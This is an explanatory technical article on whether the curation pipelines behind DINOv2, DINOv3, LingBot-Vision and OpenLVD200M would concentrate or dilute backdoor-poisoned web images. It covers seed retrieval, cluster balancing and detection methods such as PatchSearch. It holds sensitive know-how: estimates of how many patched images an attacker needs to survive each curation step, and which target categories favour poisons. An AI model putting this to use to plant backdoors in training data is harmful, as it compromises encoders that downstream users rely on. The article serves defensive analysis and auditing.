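After removing near-duplicates, the DINOv2 team had 744 million web images but trained on only a fraction of them. They chose that fraction by searching for images similar to those in trusted datasets, called seed sets. The search doesn't check whether anyone has altered an image. It would discard a patched photo of something no seed image resembles, but it could keep a patched photo of a Rottweiler, because the seed sets contain many Rottweilers.

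### How DINOv2's retrieval works

Oquab and colleagues describe the procedure in their appendix:

1. Compute features for all seed and pool images with an existing encoder, which had learned without labels from ImageNet-22k, a 14-million-image version of ImageNet.
2. For each seed set with more than a million images, retrieve a fixed number of the most similar pool images for every seed image. The number was 4 for ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks, and 32 for ImageNet-1k, because the team wanted those images to be a core part of the dataset.
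3. For smaller seed sets, divide the pool into 100,000 clusters of similar images. Find every cluster that matches more than three of the set's images, and take 10,000 pool images from each.
4. If this gives more than a million images for one small seed set, keep only a million.
5. Add three of the large curated datasets themselves, including ImageNet-22k.

The main text describes the third step slightly differently, as sampling from each seed image's cluster. The totals below are calculated from the counts in the appendix.

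| Part of LVD-142M | Images |
|---|---|
| Curated datasets, added directly | 17.2 million |
| Neighbours of ImageNet-22k images | 56.8 million |
| Neighbours of ImageNet-1k images | 41.0 million |
| Neighbours of Google Landmarks images | 6.3 million |
| Images from clusters matching 21 smaller seed sets | 20.8 million |

Retrieval therefore supplied about 125 million images. ImageNet-1k has only 1.28 million images but brought in almost a third of them.

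The description mentions no minimum similarity. A seed image with few lookalikes in the pool would still get its 4 or 32 neighbours, even if some were poor matches, so an odd-looking poison could be selected when no closer match was available.

### The concentration factor

The effect of retrieval on poisons depends on how often it keeps them compared with other images. The concentration factor is

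$$C = \frac{R_{\text{poison}}}{R_{\text{all}}}$$

where $R_{\text{poison}}$ is the retention rate of poisons and $R_{\text{all}}$ is the retention rate of all images in the pool. If *C* is above 1, poisons make up a larger share of the retrieved images than of the pool. If it is below 1, they make up a smaller share.

For DINOv2, $R_{\text{all}}$ is about 17%, or 125 million of the 744 million images in the deduplicated pool. If retrieval kept every poison, *C* would be about 6. The poisons' share of the finished training set would be 5.2 times their share of the deduplicated pool, slightly less than *C*, because the training set also contains 17 million images added directly. These factors are calculated from image counts rather than measured.

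The 17% is probably too high because the counts include overlaps. The appendix lists exactly 4 or 32 retrieved images per image in the large seed sets, although similar seed images often share neighbours. Oquab and colleagues chose 4 partly because larger numbers produced more of these overlaps. If a fifth of the 125 million were repeats, retrieval would have kept 13% of the pool, and the highest possible *C* would be 7.4. The paper doesn't say whether repeats stayed in the training set. If they did, the encoder would have trained more often on a poison close to several seed images.

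In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured the same ratio for automatic selectors that score text examples and keep the best ones for fine-tuning language models. One set of harmful examples had a concentration factor of 1.21 with one selector and 0.27 with another. When the supplier adapted examples to the selector, the factor ranged from 0 to 6.67 in the main results, depending on the selector and the kind of harm. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that, for labelled images, a selector favouring uncertain examples picked poisons far more often than random selection did.

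Neither kind of selector chooses images by similarity to seed images, so the numbers don't apply to DINOv2. The results still show that a selection step can concentrate or dilute the same poisons, and that its effect has to be measured for each kind of poison.

### Competition for places near large seed sets

The main reason to expect retrieval to concentrate poisons is that poisons aimed at a target category usually show that category, and many likely targets appear in the seed sets. All ten targets in Saha and colleagues' experiment are ImageNet-1k categories.

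A poison gets into the training set if it is among the 32 nearest neighbours of an ImageNet-1k image. Looking like a Rottweiler doesn't guarantee that, because other Rottweiler pictures in the pool may be nearer. ImageNet-1k has about 1,300 Rottweiler images, which together retrieve up to 41,600 pool images (1,300 × 32). Whether that includes most poisons depends on how many Rottweiler pictures the pool contains.

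The table shows four possibilities. It assumes that:

- Rottweiler seeds retrieve Rottweilers until none are left;
- no image is retrieved twice;
- poisons are as likely to be retrieved as clean Rottweilers;
- poisons can't get in through other seed images;
- poisons are few compared with clean Rottweilers.

The frequencies are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Rottweilers in the pool | Clean images | Retention rate | Concentration factor | Poisons kept out of 650 |
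|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7,440 | 100% | 6.0 | 650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74,400 | 56% | 3.3 | 363 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 248,000 | 17% | 1.0 | 109 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 744,000 | 6% | 0.3 | 36 |

On these assumptions, retrieval concentrates poisons if the target makes up less than about 1 in 3,000 pool images, and dilutes them if it is more common. The threshold drops to about 1 in 48,000 for a category that appears in ImageNet-22k but not in ImageNet-1k, because such a category has about 650 seed images on average and each retrieves only four neighbours, which makes 2,600 places.

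These examples apply to poisons made from new photographs, since the removal of near-duplicates would probably have deleted most patched ImageNet images already.

If success depends on the number of different poisons rather than their rate, retrieval cannot make the attack easier, because it never increases that number. In the rarest case in the table, though, it would not remove any poisons either. The sceptical estimate that an attacker needs 5,500 poisons in the pool to get 650 into the training set assumed that curation treats poisons like average images. After deduplication, the number needed could be as low as 650 or, for the most common category in the table, about 11,600.

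If success depends on the poison rate, retrieval offers stronger protection. Even if poisons filled all 41,600 places near the Rottweiler seeds, they would make up only 0.03% of LVD-142M, well below the 0.5% used in the standard experiment. Uploading more patched Rottweilers wouldn't get past this limit, although some could enter through other seed images.

If the poisons' share of the target category matters most, retrieval may have little effect. It brings in clean Rottweilers along with the poisoned ones, and the datasets added directly contain more clean ones. With 650 poisons and 7,440 clean Rottweilers in the pool, poisons would make up 8.0% of the category before retrieval. They would make up 6.9% afterwards if retrieval keeps all these images and ImageNet-22k adds 1,300 clean Rottweilers.

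### Small seed sets and the one-million cap

Small seed sets select whole clusters, so a poison only has to be in a selected cluster and survive the random cuts, even if it isn't one of the images closest to a seed. The team used Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of 3,680 cat and dog pictures, to retrieve 2.75 million images, then reduced these to a million. If the cut was random, a poison among the 2.75 million had a 36% chance of staying.

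The size of the cap's effect varies greatly between seed sets. The last two columns are calculated and apply only to poisons among the retrieved images.

| Seed set | Seed images | Images retrieved | Chance of surviving the cap | Concentration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 2,501 | 1.01 million | 99% | 5.9 |
| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 1.39 million | 72% | 4.3 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 2.75 million | 36% | 2.2 |
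| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 7.22 million | 14% | 0.8 |
| Food-101 | 75,750 | 21.67 million | 5% | 0.3 |
| Met (artworks) | 397,121 | 62.86 million | 2% | 0.1 |

Using more seed images doesn't always make a poisoned image more likely to be selected. Food-101 has about 20 times as many images as Oxford-IIIT Pet, but its images match so many clusters that the cap removes 95% of the images retrieved for it.

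A poison may also miss the initial selection of 10,000 images from its cluster. If an Oxford-IIIT Pet cluster contained 20,000 images, this step would leave out half of them before the cap applied. A poison's overall chance of being selected would fall to 18%, with a concentration factor of about 1.1. But a cluster can match several seed sets, which would give the poison more than one chance.

The published counts leave some doubt about the size of these clusters. All the totals for small seed sets are multiples of 10,000, as if every selected cluster had supplied the full 10,000 images. But 744 million images across 100,000 clusters is an average of only 7,440 per cluster. Perhaps the selected clusters were unusually large, the team clustered the pool before removing near-duplicates, or the counts are nominal. If the 275 clusters for Oxford-IIIT Pet were of average size, they would contain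 only about 2.05 million images, and each image would have a 49% chance of surviving the cap.

### What a trigger does to retrieval

The figures so far are based on the assumption that a Rottweiler picture with a trigger patch is as likely to be retrieved as any other Rottweiler picture. The trigger could make retrieval less likely by moving the picture's features away from those of the seed images, which have no triggers. No published study appears to have run poisoned images through DINOv2's retrieval, so the evidence is indirect.

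The closest evidence is how encoders that never trained on poisons handle triggered images. Saha and colleagues tested such encoders with the trigger from their Rottweiler run and calculated the share of correct answers.

| Encoder trained on clean data | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% | 46.4% | 7% |
| BYOL | 60.0% | 52.8% | 12% |
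| Masked autoencoder | 64.2% | 54.4% | 15% |

The trigger lowered accuracy somewhat, but the classifier still recognised most of the images it had recognised without the trigger. For MoCo v2 and BYOL, the trigger also didn't cause more images to be classified as Rottweilers. If retention fell in the same proportion as correct classifications, a concentration factor of 6 would drop to between 5.1 and 5.6. This estimate is rough because DINOv2's retrieval used a much larger encoder, and because an image's nearest neighbours can change even if it stays in the right category.

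Nearest neighbours are less stable than predicted categories when an image's crop shifts slightly. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop of each test image by one pixel and used DINOv2 to find its nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class. The neighbour stayed the same 85% of the time, and the predicted category 98% of the time. With a nine-pixel shift, the figures were 75% and 96%.

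A patch covers about 5% of the image, so it could change the exact neighbours more than a one-pixel shift does. This would make it hard to predict whether a particular poison is selected. That uncertainty matters less for several hundred poisons together, since the patch could add some to the selection and remove others. Cluster-based retrieval should also be less sensitive to the patch, because small movements within a cluster don't affect selection.

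The effect of a trigger on retrieval probably depends on how common the target is. If the pool has fewer Rottweiler images than there are retrieval places, a patched one can be slightly further from the seeds and still be retrieved. If it has hundreds of thousands, even a small disadvantage could matter, because clean images would take most of the places. The fixed number of neighbours therefore suggests that retrieval may dilute poisons for common targets even more than the earlier table indicates, though this is an inference.

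Tests with partly hidden objects also suggest that a small patch may do little harm. In *PoseBench* (2026), which tests how well encoders capture an object's pose, heavy occlusion hurt DINOv2's retrieval less than that of any other encoder except one, which performed poorly at every level of occlusion. The heaviest occlusion left less than a quarter of the object's surface visible. But a plain obstruction may affect features differently from a bright coloured square, and a different encoder selected DINOv2's training images.

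Other kinds of poison could behave differently. CorruptEncoder places a small object on an unrelated background, so its poisons might resemble seeds that show similar backgrounds rather than the target. They could still enter the training set, but that would depend on both the object and the background. CTRL's faint trigger leaves the visible subject unchanged but may still change the image's features.

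Gupta and Passerone show that small pixel changes can be clearly detectable in an image's features. They altered images to fool a classifier, then trained detectors on features from ImageBind, a large public encoder. Their best detector separated altered from normal images perfectly in the initial tests. However, the alterations were not backdoor triggers, and the study did not involve retrieval.

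Retrieval also wouldn't necessarily group poisons together. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) expect images with the same trigger to cluster in the features of an encoder trained on those poisons. But DINOv2's retrieval encoder, like its copy detector, was not trained on the web pool.

The concentration factor includes both the trigger's effect and the advantage of showing a category that the seeds cover. Comparing poisons with the same photographs without the trigger, as in the proposed test of deduplication, would isolate the trigger's effect.

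### What public seed sets reveal

The DINOv2 paper lists its seed sets, which are public research datasets, so an attacker can see which subjects retrieval is likely to favour. The team chose these datasets to suit a wide range of later tasks, so the attacker also knows that they cover many of the categories downstream users care about.

This knowledge doesn't let the attacker predict which images get in. The pool and its cluster boundaries are not public, and the attacker can't see how many clean images are candidates for each place. Before the first paper appeared, outsiders would also have had to guess the seed sets. They could guess much better for a future encoder built the same way.

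Keeping seed sets secret would make them harder for an attacker to guess, but ordinary pictures of common categories would still resemble the seeds. Checking the seeds is more practical than checking the pool. However, a clean seed set can't guarantee clean neighbours, because the search selects images by similarity and doesn't test whether they have been altered.

### LingBot-Vision's larger pool

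Seed retrieval remains in use. Fu and colleagues used it for their 2026 encoder, LingBot-Vision, starting with an in-house pool of about 2 billion web images. Their seeds included ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k, Google Landmarks, Mapillary street scenes and twenty smaller datasets. As in DINOv2, they searched for neighbours of individual seed images when a seed set was large and used clusters when it was small.

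Retrieval and deduplication left about 143 million pool images. With the curated datasets added directly, the final collection had 160.75 million. That gives an overall retention rate of about 7%, so a group of poisons that survived every step would have a concentration factor of 14. DINOv2's factor could reach about 10 if its retention rate were also calculated from the pool before near-duplicate removal (1.2 billion images, according to the main text). These are upper limits, so LingBot-Vision's higher factor doesn't mean that its pipeline kept more poisons.

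The actual factor is harder to estimate than for DINOv2. Fu and colleagues don't report how many neighbours they retrieved per seed, how many clusters they used or how many images each seed set retrieved. Their pool is also private, so outsiders can't work out how common each category was. Training images were sampled uniformly from the final collection, so poisons would have made up the same share of training examples as of the collection.

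LingBot-Vision also used a different encoder for retrieval, a public DINOv2 model trained on web images. If that model had a backdoor, it could rate any image containing the trigger as similar to seed images from the backdoor's target category. Retrieval could then favour new poisons with the same trigger, so a backdoor in one encoder could affect the next encoder's training data. There is no evidence that this happened, and DINOv2's own retrieval avoided this particular risk by using an encoder trained on ImageNet-22k.

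### Selection without seed sets

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises DINOv2 and DINOv3 for relying too much on benchmark datasets, because they retrieve images similar to benchmarks and also train repeatedly on benchmark images, in some cases up to 100 times as often. That repetition could help protect against web poisons, though this is an inference. If trusted images fill more of the training batches, they leave less room for web images, including poisoned ones.

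The paper instead starts with 2 billion web images and favours those that a model reconstructs poorly. It keeps each image with a probability equal to its reconstruction loss, at least when that loss is between 0 and 1. A separate filter removes images with little colour variety, which are often mostly text. The method is meant to reduce the number of simple product pictures without using benchmarks as a guide.

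If only the loss-based step were used, the concentration factor would be the average loss of the poisons divided by the average loss of the pool. To use invented figures, if patched animal photographs had an average loss of 0.6 and the pool 0.3, the factor would be 2. Clean animal photographs would be favored almost as much, unless the patch was unusually easy or hard to reconstruct. Removing the seed sets would end the preference for images that resemble benchmarks, but poisons made from detailed photographs could still be more likely than average to be selected.

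## Whether balancing across clusters gives poisons more weight

Siméoni and colleagues also used no seed images to select LVD-1689M, the largest published part of DINOv3's training data. They grouped their Instagram pool by visual similarity and drew images more evenly across the groups than proportional sampling would. This cluster-balanced sampling thins out common subjects and keeps a larger share of rare ones. A poison's chance of reaching the training set therefore depends on which images the software groups it with.

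### Why developers balance web images

A few subjects take up much of any large web collection. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) give websites and dogs as examples of common subjects and plungers as a rare one. They argue that this imbalance biases an encoder towards the common subjects. To test this, they resampled ImageNet so that its category sizes followed a power law, with varying degrees of imbalance, and trained an encoder on each version. Accuracy fell from 82.7% with the original dataset to 79.0% with mild imbalance and 57.0% with the most extreme.

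With labelled images, a developer could take the same number from each category, but without labels, clusters have to stand in for categories. Developers usually make the clusters with k-means, which divides images into a chosen number of clusters and places the centres to minimise the total squared distance between images and their nearest centres. Taking an equal number of images from each cluster balances the data only if every subject fills about the same number of clusters, and common subjects fill many more than rare ones. When Vo and colleagues divided a web collection into 10,000 clusters, about 300 of them showed websites.

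They explain this with an example in which 5,000 points lie close together around 1 on a line, two more lie at 2 and another two at 3. Three clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3 look natural, but k-means gets a lower total distance by splitting the points around 1 in half and merging the other four into one cluster. A small group of unusual images, poisoned or not, may therefore share a cluster with other rare images.

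### How hierarchical k-means works

Vo and colleagues' solution is to run k-means repeatedly:

1. Compute features for every image and divide the images into a very large number of small clusters.
2. Treat each cluster's centre as a single point, and group these centres into fewer, larger clusters. Repeat for several levels.
3. At each level above the lowest, take a few points near the centre of each cluster, run k-means on those points alone, and assign all the level's points to the new centres. Vo and colleagues did this resampling ten times per level.
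4. Divide the target number of images among the highest-level clusters, then divide each cluster's allocation among the smaller clusters inside it, down to the lowest level.

The second step weakens the influence of common subjects because each centre counts once, whether it represents ten images or ten thousand. Resampling weakens this influence further by giving crowded and sparse clusters a similar number of points.

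The theory behind this concerns the density of the data, *p*, which is high where many images have similar features. With enough clusters in *d* dimensions, the density of k-means centres is proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$, and after *t* rounds to

$$p^{\left(\frac{d}{d+2}\right)^t}$$

An exponent of 1 would mean that the centres are as unevenly spread as the images, and an exponent of 0 that they are perfectly even. The exponent falls more slowly when *d* is larger. After 31 rounds, the number of k-means runs Vo and colleagues give for their four-level version, it would still be 0.94 for 1,024-dimensional features, but 0.05 if the features really varied in only about 20 directions. With equal allocations, an image would be 1.5 times as likely to survive as one from a region a thousand times denser if the exponent were 0.94, and up to 700 times as likely if it were 0.05. These are rough calculations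 from an idealised formula, but they show that we can't tell from theory alone how much weight rare images gain.

### Sharing out a quota

The fourth step uses a simple rule. If the target is *N* images and the clusters have sizes $s_j$, the software looks for the quota *n* that brings

$$\sum_j \min(n, s_j)$$

as close as possible to *N*. Clusters larger than *n* supply *n* images each, and smaller ones supply everything they have. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) describes the method as "effectively upsampling rare concepts", but no image appears twice. Rare images gain weight only because the software discards so many common ones.

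Suppose a developer wants 100,000 images from a pool of a million that has three clusters. The quota is then 49,500. Each row also shows what would happen to 200 poisons if they were all in that cluster and counted in its size.

| Cluster | Images in the pool | Images kept | Retention rate | Concentration factor | Poisons kept out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 900,000 | 49,500 | 5.5% | 0.55 | 11 |
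| Bicycles | 99,000 | 49,500 | 50% | 5 | 100 |
| Plungers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 200 |

With a mean retention rate of 10%, the concentration factor can't exceed 10, because no image can do better than certain survival.

Within a cluster, random sampling is equally likely to select each image, whether poisoned or clean. The 200 poisons make up 20% of the plunger cluster both before and after sampling. If an attack's success depends on the poisons' share of the target category, balancing makes no difference when that category corresponds to a single cluster.

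But a category can spread over several clusters. Suppose the small cluster showed an unusual kind of dog instead of plungers. Poisons in that cluster would rise from 0.02% of all dog pictures in the pool to 0.4% of those in the training set, about an 18-fold increase. This exceeds the tenfold limit on the increase in their share of the whole dataset, because balancing also removes most of the ordinary dog pictures.

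### What balancing gained

Vo and colleagues trained DINOv2-style encoders on their raw pool and on balanced selections from it. The table gives results for a medium-sized network. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel, and iNaturalist covers thousands of plant and animal species. The Oxford test measures how well an encoder finds other pictures of the same landmark.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 | Oxford landmarks |
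|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 82.8 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 14.3 |
| One level of clusters | 83.9 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 16.3 |
| Two levels | 84.5 | 65.4 | 73.8 | 24.7 |
| Four levels | 84.7 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 32.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose by two points, while harder and rarer categories gained much more. With a larger network, the gains were smaller, and the raw pool did slightly better on the Oxford test, segmentation and depth estimation.

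Vo and colleagues trace the segmentation and depth results to a few very common subjects. Nine of the pool's 50 largest clusters showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. Together they held more than 35 million images, or 5% of the pool, but only about 600,000 of these reached the balanced set, where they made up 0.6%. Their retention rate was about 1.7% and their concentration factor was 0.12 (calculated). A poisoned image that blended into one of these clusters would have had roughly the same chance of being kept, so an attacker would have needed about 38,000 in the pool to get 650 into the balanced set.

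The choice of starting centres for the clusters also matters. Vo and colleagues started k-means with centres chosen by k-means++, which tends to spread them out. When they picked the centres at random instead, most of the benefit on ImageNet and ImageNet-A disappeared. Spread-out starting centres probably also make an isolated group of poisons more likely to get its own cluster, though this is an inference.

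### DINOv3's mixture

Siméoni and colleagues used the same method on a much larger scale. They computed features with DINOv2 and built five levels of clusters, from 200 million at the lowest level to 25,000 at the highest. Balanced sampling kept 1,689 million of about 17 billion images, an average of 10%.

The training data also included images selected from the same pool by seed retrieval, as well as public datasets, including ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k and a collection of Mapillary street scenes. A poison in the pool could therefore enter the training set through either balancing or retrieval, which favoured different images. Balancing might drop a patched picture of a common dog breed, but retrieval might still select it because it resembled an ImageNet picture. If both steps selected it, the encoder could train on it more often.

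One tenth of the batches contained only ImageNet-1k images, and the rest mixed images from all the other parts. Siméoni and colleagues give no ratios for these parts in their account of the mixture, so it is uncertain how many times the encoder would have seen a poison in LVD-1689M. If LVD-1689M supplied all the images in the mixed batches, the encoder would have made about 2.2 passes through it in a million steps. If it supplied half, the encoder would have made about 1.1 passes (both calculated).

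Siméoni and colleagues compared four versions of the data in shorter training runs of 200,000 steps:

| Training data | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
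| Full mixture | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Clustering beat the raw pool on four of the five tests, by as much as 22 points on Paris landmarks, and the full mixture was best on all five. These tests did not measure the effect of poisons, but the results give developers a strong reason to keep balancing their data regardless of how balancing affects security.

### Where poisons would fall in the hierarchy

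The effect that DINOv3's balancing would have on 650 poisons depends on which clusters their features place them in. We found no published measurement of this effect, so the estimates below come from the sampling rule and the cluster counts.

#### Poisons that blend into a common category

The features came from DINOv2, which had not trained on this pool. Saha and colleagues' tests on clean encoders showed that encoders that have never learned a trigger mostly still recognise the object in a triggered picture, so images of patched Rottweilers would probably fall into the same clusters as images of clean ones. If dogs are as common on Instagram as on the wider web, balancing would keep less than 10% of the dog images.

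Balancing would not thin all dog images equally, though. Vo and colleagues found that lower-level clusters capture finer distinctions, such as between motorbikes by the sea and motorbikes by a lake. Because balancing divides the allocation at every level, a poisoned image of a dog in an unusual setting would have a better chance of being kept than one in a typical portrait.

#### Poisons in a rare category

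DINOv3 drew 1,689 million images from 25,000 highest-level clusters, so the quota for each cluster was at least 67,560 images. Any highest-level cluster smaller than that would be kept whole, including any poisons in it. But the average highest-level cluster held 680,000 images, about ten times the minimum quota. A category with only a few thousand pictures would probably fall in a cluster with many other subjects and have to share the cluster's quota with them at the next level down.

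Every poison could still be kept if the poisons were scattered among many small clusters at the lowest level of the hierarchy. Clusters at that level are allocated an average of 8.4 images, so those with eight or fewer would often be kept whole. Keeping every poison would give a concentration factor of 10.

#### Poisons that form their own group

Whether poisons gain the most from having their own cluster depends on the level at which they separate from other images. The table assumes that all 650 poisons form one cluster at the level shown, with no other images in it, and that this cluster receives the average allocation for its level.

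| Level | Clusters | Average images kept per cluster | Poisons kept out of 650 | Concentration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 200 million | 8.4 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Second | 8 million | 211 | 211 | 3.3 |
| Third | 800,000 | 2,111 | 650 | 10 |
| Fourth | 100,000 | 16,890 | 650 | 10 |
| Highest | 25,000 | 67,560 | 650 | 10 |

Nearly identical poisons would tend to stay together in one lowest-level cluster, since splitting a tight group hardly reduces the total distance between images and their cluster centers. Balancing would then cut them to a few, much as copy detection would. If the poisons varied as much as ordinary pictures, k-means might divide them into about eight clusters of average size. About 65 of them would then survive balancing, the same 10% as for the whole pool. Balancing would keep all the poisons only if they differed enough from everything else to form a separate cluster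 at a higher level.

Real allocations could be far from these averages. A cluster surrounded by very small clusters would receive their unused places, while a cluster in a crowded branch would receive fewer places.

#### What this means for counts and rates

Like retrieval, balancing never adds poisons. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisons, an attacker would have to place at least 650 in the pool, and 6,500 at the average retention rate. A very common target could require several times that many.

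If an attack's success depends on the poison rate, 650 poisons would be far too few even if balancing raised their share of the data tenfold. Quotas also make high rates harder to reach, because the more images an attacker adds to one cluster, the more the sampling discards. To make up 0.5% of LVD-1689M, poisons would have to fill the entire quotas of about 125 average highest-level clusters (0.5% of 25,000).

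### OpenLVD200M and Web-SSL

Chaybouti, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *SigLino*, also used the method to build OpenLVD200M, an open collection of 200 million images drawn from 2.3 billion in two captioned datasets, LAION and DFN. They computed features with a small DINOv3 model and used four levels of clusters, from 20 million down to 20,000.

To save computing power, Chaybouti and colleagues clustered a random sample of a billion images and then assigned the rest to the nearest lowest-level clusters. Poisons outside the sample could not affect the cluster centres. This makes it harder for a small group of poisons to form its own cluster, although some would probably be in the sample. The paper reports 1.7 billion remaining images but a total of 2.3 billion, which doesn't fit a sample of a billion, so the sample was between 37% and 43% of the pool.

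Training on OpenLVD200M instead of a random selection of the same size raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 79.1% when networks classified images by comparing them with category names. Accuracy at identifying aircraft models rose by almost 19 points. But Chaybouti and colleagues trained a student network on these images to copy two existing encoders, so the results don't show how the collection would affect self-supervised training, with or without poisons.

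The maximum concentration factor depends only on what fraction of the pool a developer keeps. The factors below are calculated, and the size of the first pool is inferred from percentages that Vo and colleagues report.

| Collection | Pool | Kept | Mean retention rate | Highest concentration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, web images | About 700 million | About 100 million | 14% | 7 |
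| LVD-1689M | About 17 billion | 1,689 million | 10% | 10 |
| OpenLVD200M | 2.3 billion | 200 million | 9% | 11.5 |
| Vo and colleagues, web text | 789 million | 200 million | 25% | 3.9 |
| Vo and colleagues, satellite images | 18 million | 9 million | 50% | 2 |

Siméoni and colleagues describe Web-SSL, a 2025 project by Fan and colleagues, as scaling DINOv2's method to 7 billion parameters without data curation. They call its results promising on tasks that concern the whole image but disappointing on those that need detail, such as segmentation.

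If every image in a pool has the same chance of selection, the concentration factor is 1 for all poisons. Leaving out the balancing step would therefore help attackers who poison common categories, which balancing thins out, and hinder those who poison rare ones, which it favors. It would not undo any selection made while compiling the source images.

### Attacks on clustering

A limited search found no attack on hierarchical k-means curation and no audit of how many poisons it keeps. Researchers have attacked clustering, but usually to corrupt the clusters rather than to get particular images selected.

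*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey, describes attacks that place points between two clusters until the algorithm nearly merges them. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018) tested such attacks on a small artificial dataset. When the attacker controlled 20% of the data, the number of clusters rose from 4 to between about 7 and 14, depending on the attack method. Neither the scale nor the outcome carries over well to DINOv3, because a fifth of its pool would be 3.4 billion images and its developers fixed the number of clusters in advance.

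These attacks also assume that the attacker knows a lot. According to the 2022 survey, the attacker needs access to the data and depends heavily on knowing the feature space and the clustering model. *Sonic* (2024), a faster attack, also assumes the attacker knows how the clustering algorithm works. Part of this assumption is realistic for DINOv3, since DINOv2 is public and Vo and colleagues released their code. But an outsider would not have the 17 billion images or the resulting cluster centres, so they couldn't tell which clusters were small enough to be kept in full.

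Research on text offers a closer precedent for an audit. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models whether content planted on the web survives text extraction and quality filtering and reaches the final training set. It doesn't concern clustering, and its survival rates would not transfer to images, but the same approach could show how balancing affects each kind of poison.

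The computation needed for such an audit is falling. *e-means* (Bessa, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version of k-means that divided 10 billion DINO feature vectors into 16.7 million clusters in 22.8 GPU-hours. That figure covers one level of clustering and excludes the GPU time for computing the features and building the rest of the hierarchy. A faster algorithm doesn't improve balance by itself, because the k-means objective splits common subjects into many clusters. It would, however, make it easier to repeat the clustering with different poisons and starting centres, which matters because a small change in the clusters could decide whether poisons survive.

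## Whether poisons can be detected among billions of images

Deduplication, retrieval and balancing remove poisons only by accident. A developer could also look for poisons deliberately, at one of three stages:

- in the training data, before the final encoder learns from them;
- in the trained encoder, by testing it for a backdoor or weakening any backdoor it has;
- at use, by checking each picture that someone submits.

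Only the first approach finds the poisons themselves, and it's also the one that has to cope with more than a billion images.

### Using a backdoored encoder to find the poisons

A trigger usually has little effect on an encoder that has never trained on it. The two main detection methods for unlabeled images therefore start by training an encoder on the suspect data. If the attack works, this first encoder has the backdoor, and the developer can find the trigger by testing which small patches change its output most.

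Tejankar and colleagues call their version PatchSearch. On ImageNet-100 it has six steps:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and divide the images into 1,000 clusters by their features.
2. Pick two random images from each cluster. In each image, use a heatmap to find the 60-by-60-pixel patch that most influences which cluster the encoder puts it in.
3. Paste that patch onto 1,000 test images and count how many move to the patch's own cluster. The count is the image's poison score.
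4. Drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until no clusters remain.
5. Paste the 20 highest-scoring patches onto other training images, and train a small classifier to recognise images that contain them.
6. Run the classifier on the whole dataset, delete everything it flags, and train a new encoder on the rest.

The third step works because a patch showing a dog's ear rarely changes how an encoder groups unrelated pictures, while a trigger often does. The table gives averages over the same ten targets as the standard experiment.

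| First encoder | Poisons | Share of poisons found | Images deleted | Share of deleted images that were poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 650 | 98.0% | 1,115 | 58.8% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 650 | 98.8% | 1,567 | 48.3% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 1,300 | 99.0% | 2,368 | 59.5% |

With ViT-B and 650 poisons, the new encoder produced an average of 40 false positives on images containing the trigger. The poisoned encoder produced 1,709, and an encoder trained on clean data produced 27.

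PatchSearch also worked in a test closer to a web attack, because the poisons were additional images. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 patched pictures of one dish from Food-101 to ImageNet-100. On average across four dishes, the trigger caused about 63% of eligible food pictures to be misclassified as the target dish (calculated), and PatchSearch found 99.7% of the poisons.

However, the search fails if the first encoder has learned the backdoor only weakly. With MoCo v2 and ResNet-18, only about half of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisons, although the trigger still caused some 700 false positives. Tejankar and colleagues avoided this problem by searching with the more vulnerable ViT-B and training the final ResNet-18 on the remaining data. They also assume that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object, which excludes triggers like CTRL's that cover the whole image.

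Cluster Activation Masking, a method by Qian and colleagues, changes the second step of PatchSearch and keeps the others almost the same. It covers a random square of the image and checks whether the encoder now puts the image in a different cluster, or further from the centre of the same one. It repeats this with 256 squares and adds up the results to find the area that most affects the clustering. Covering the trigger on a patched Rottweiler should move the image from the trigger's cluster to the one for ordinary Rottweilers.

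On ImageNet-100 with 650 poisoned images, Cluster Activation Masking found 98.7% of them and deleted 1,571 images, 49.3% of which were poisoned. After retraining, the attack's average success rate fell from 38.8% to 0.7%.

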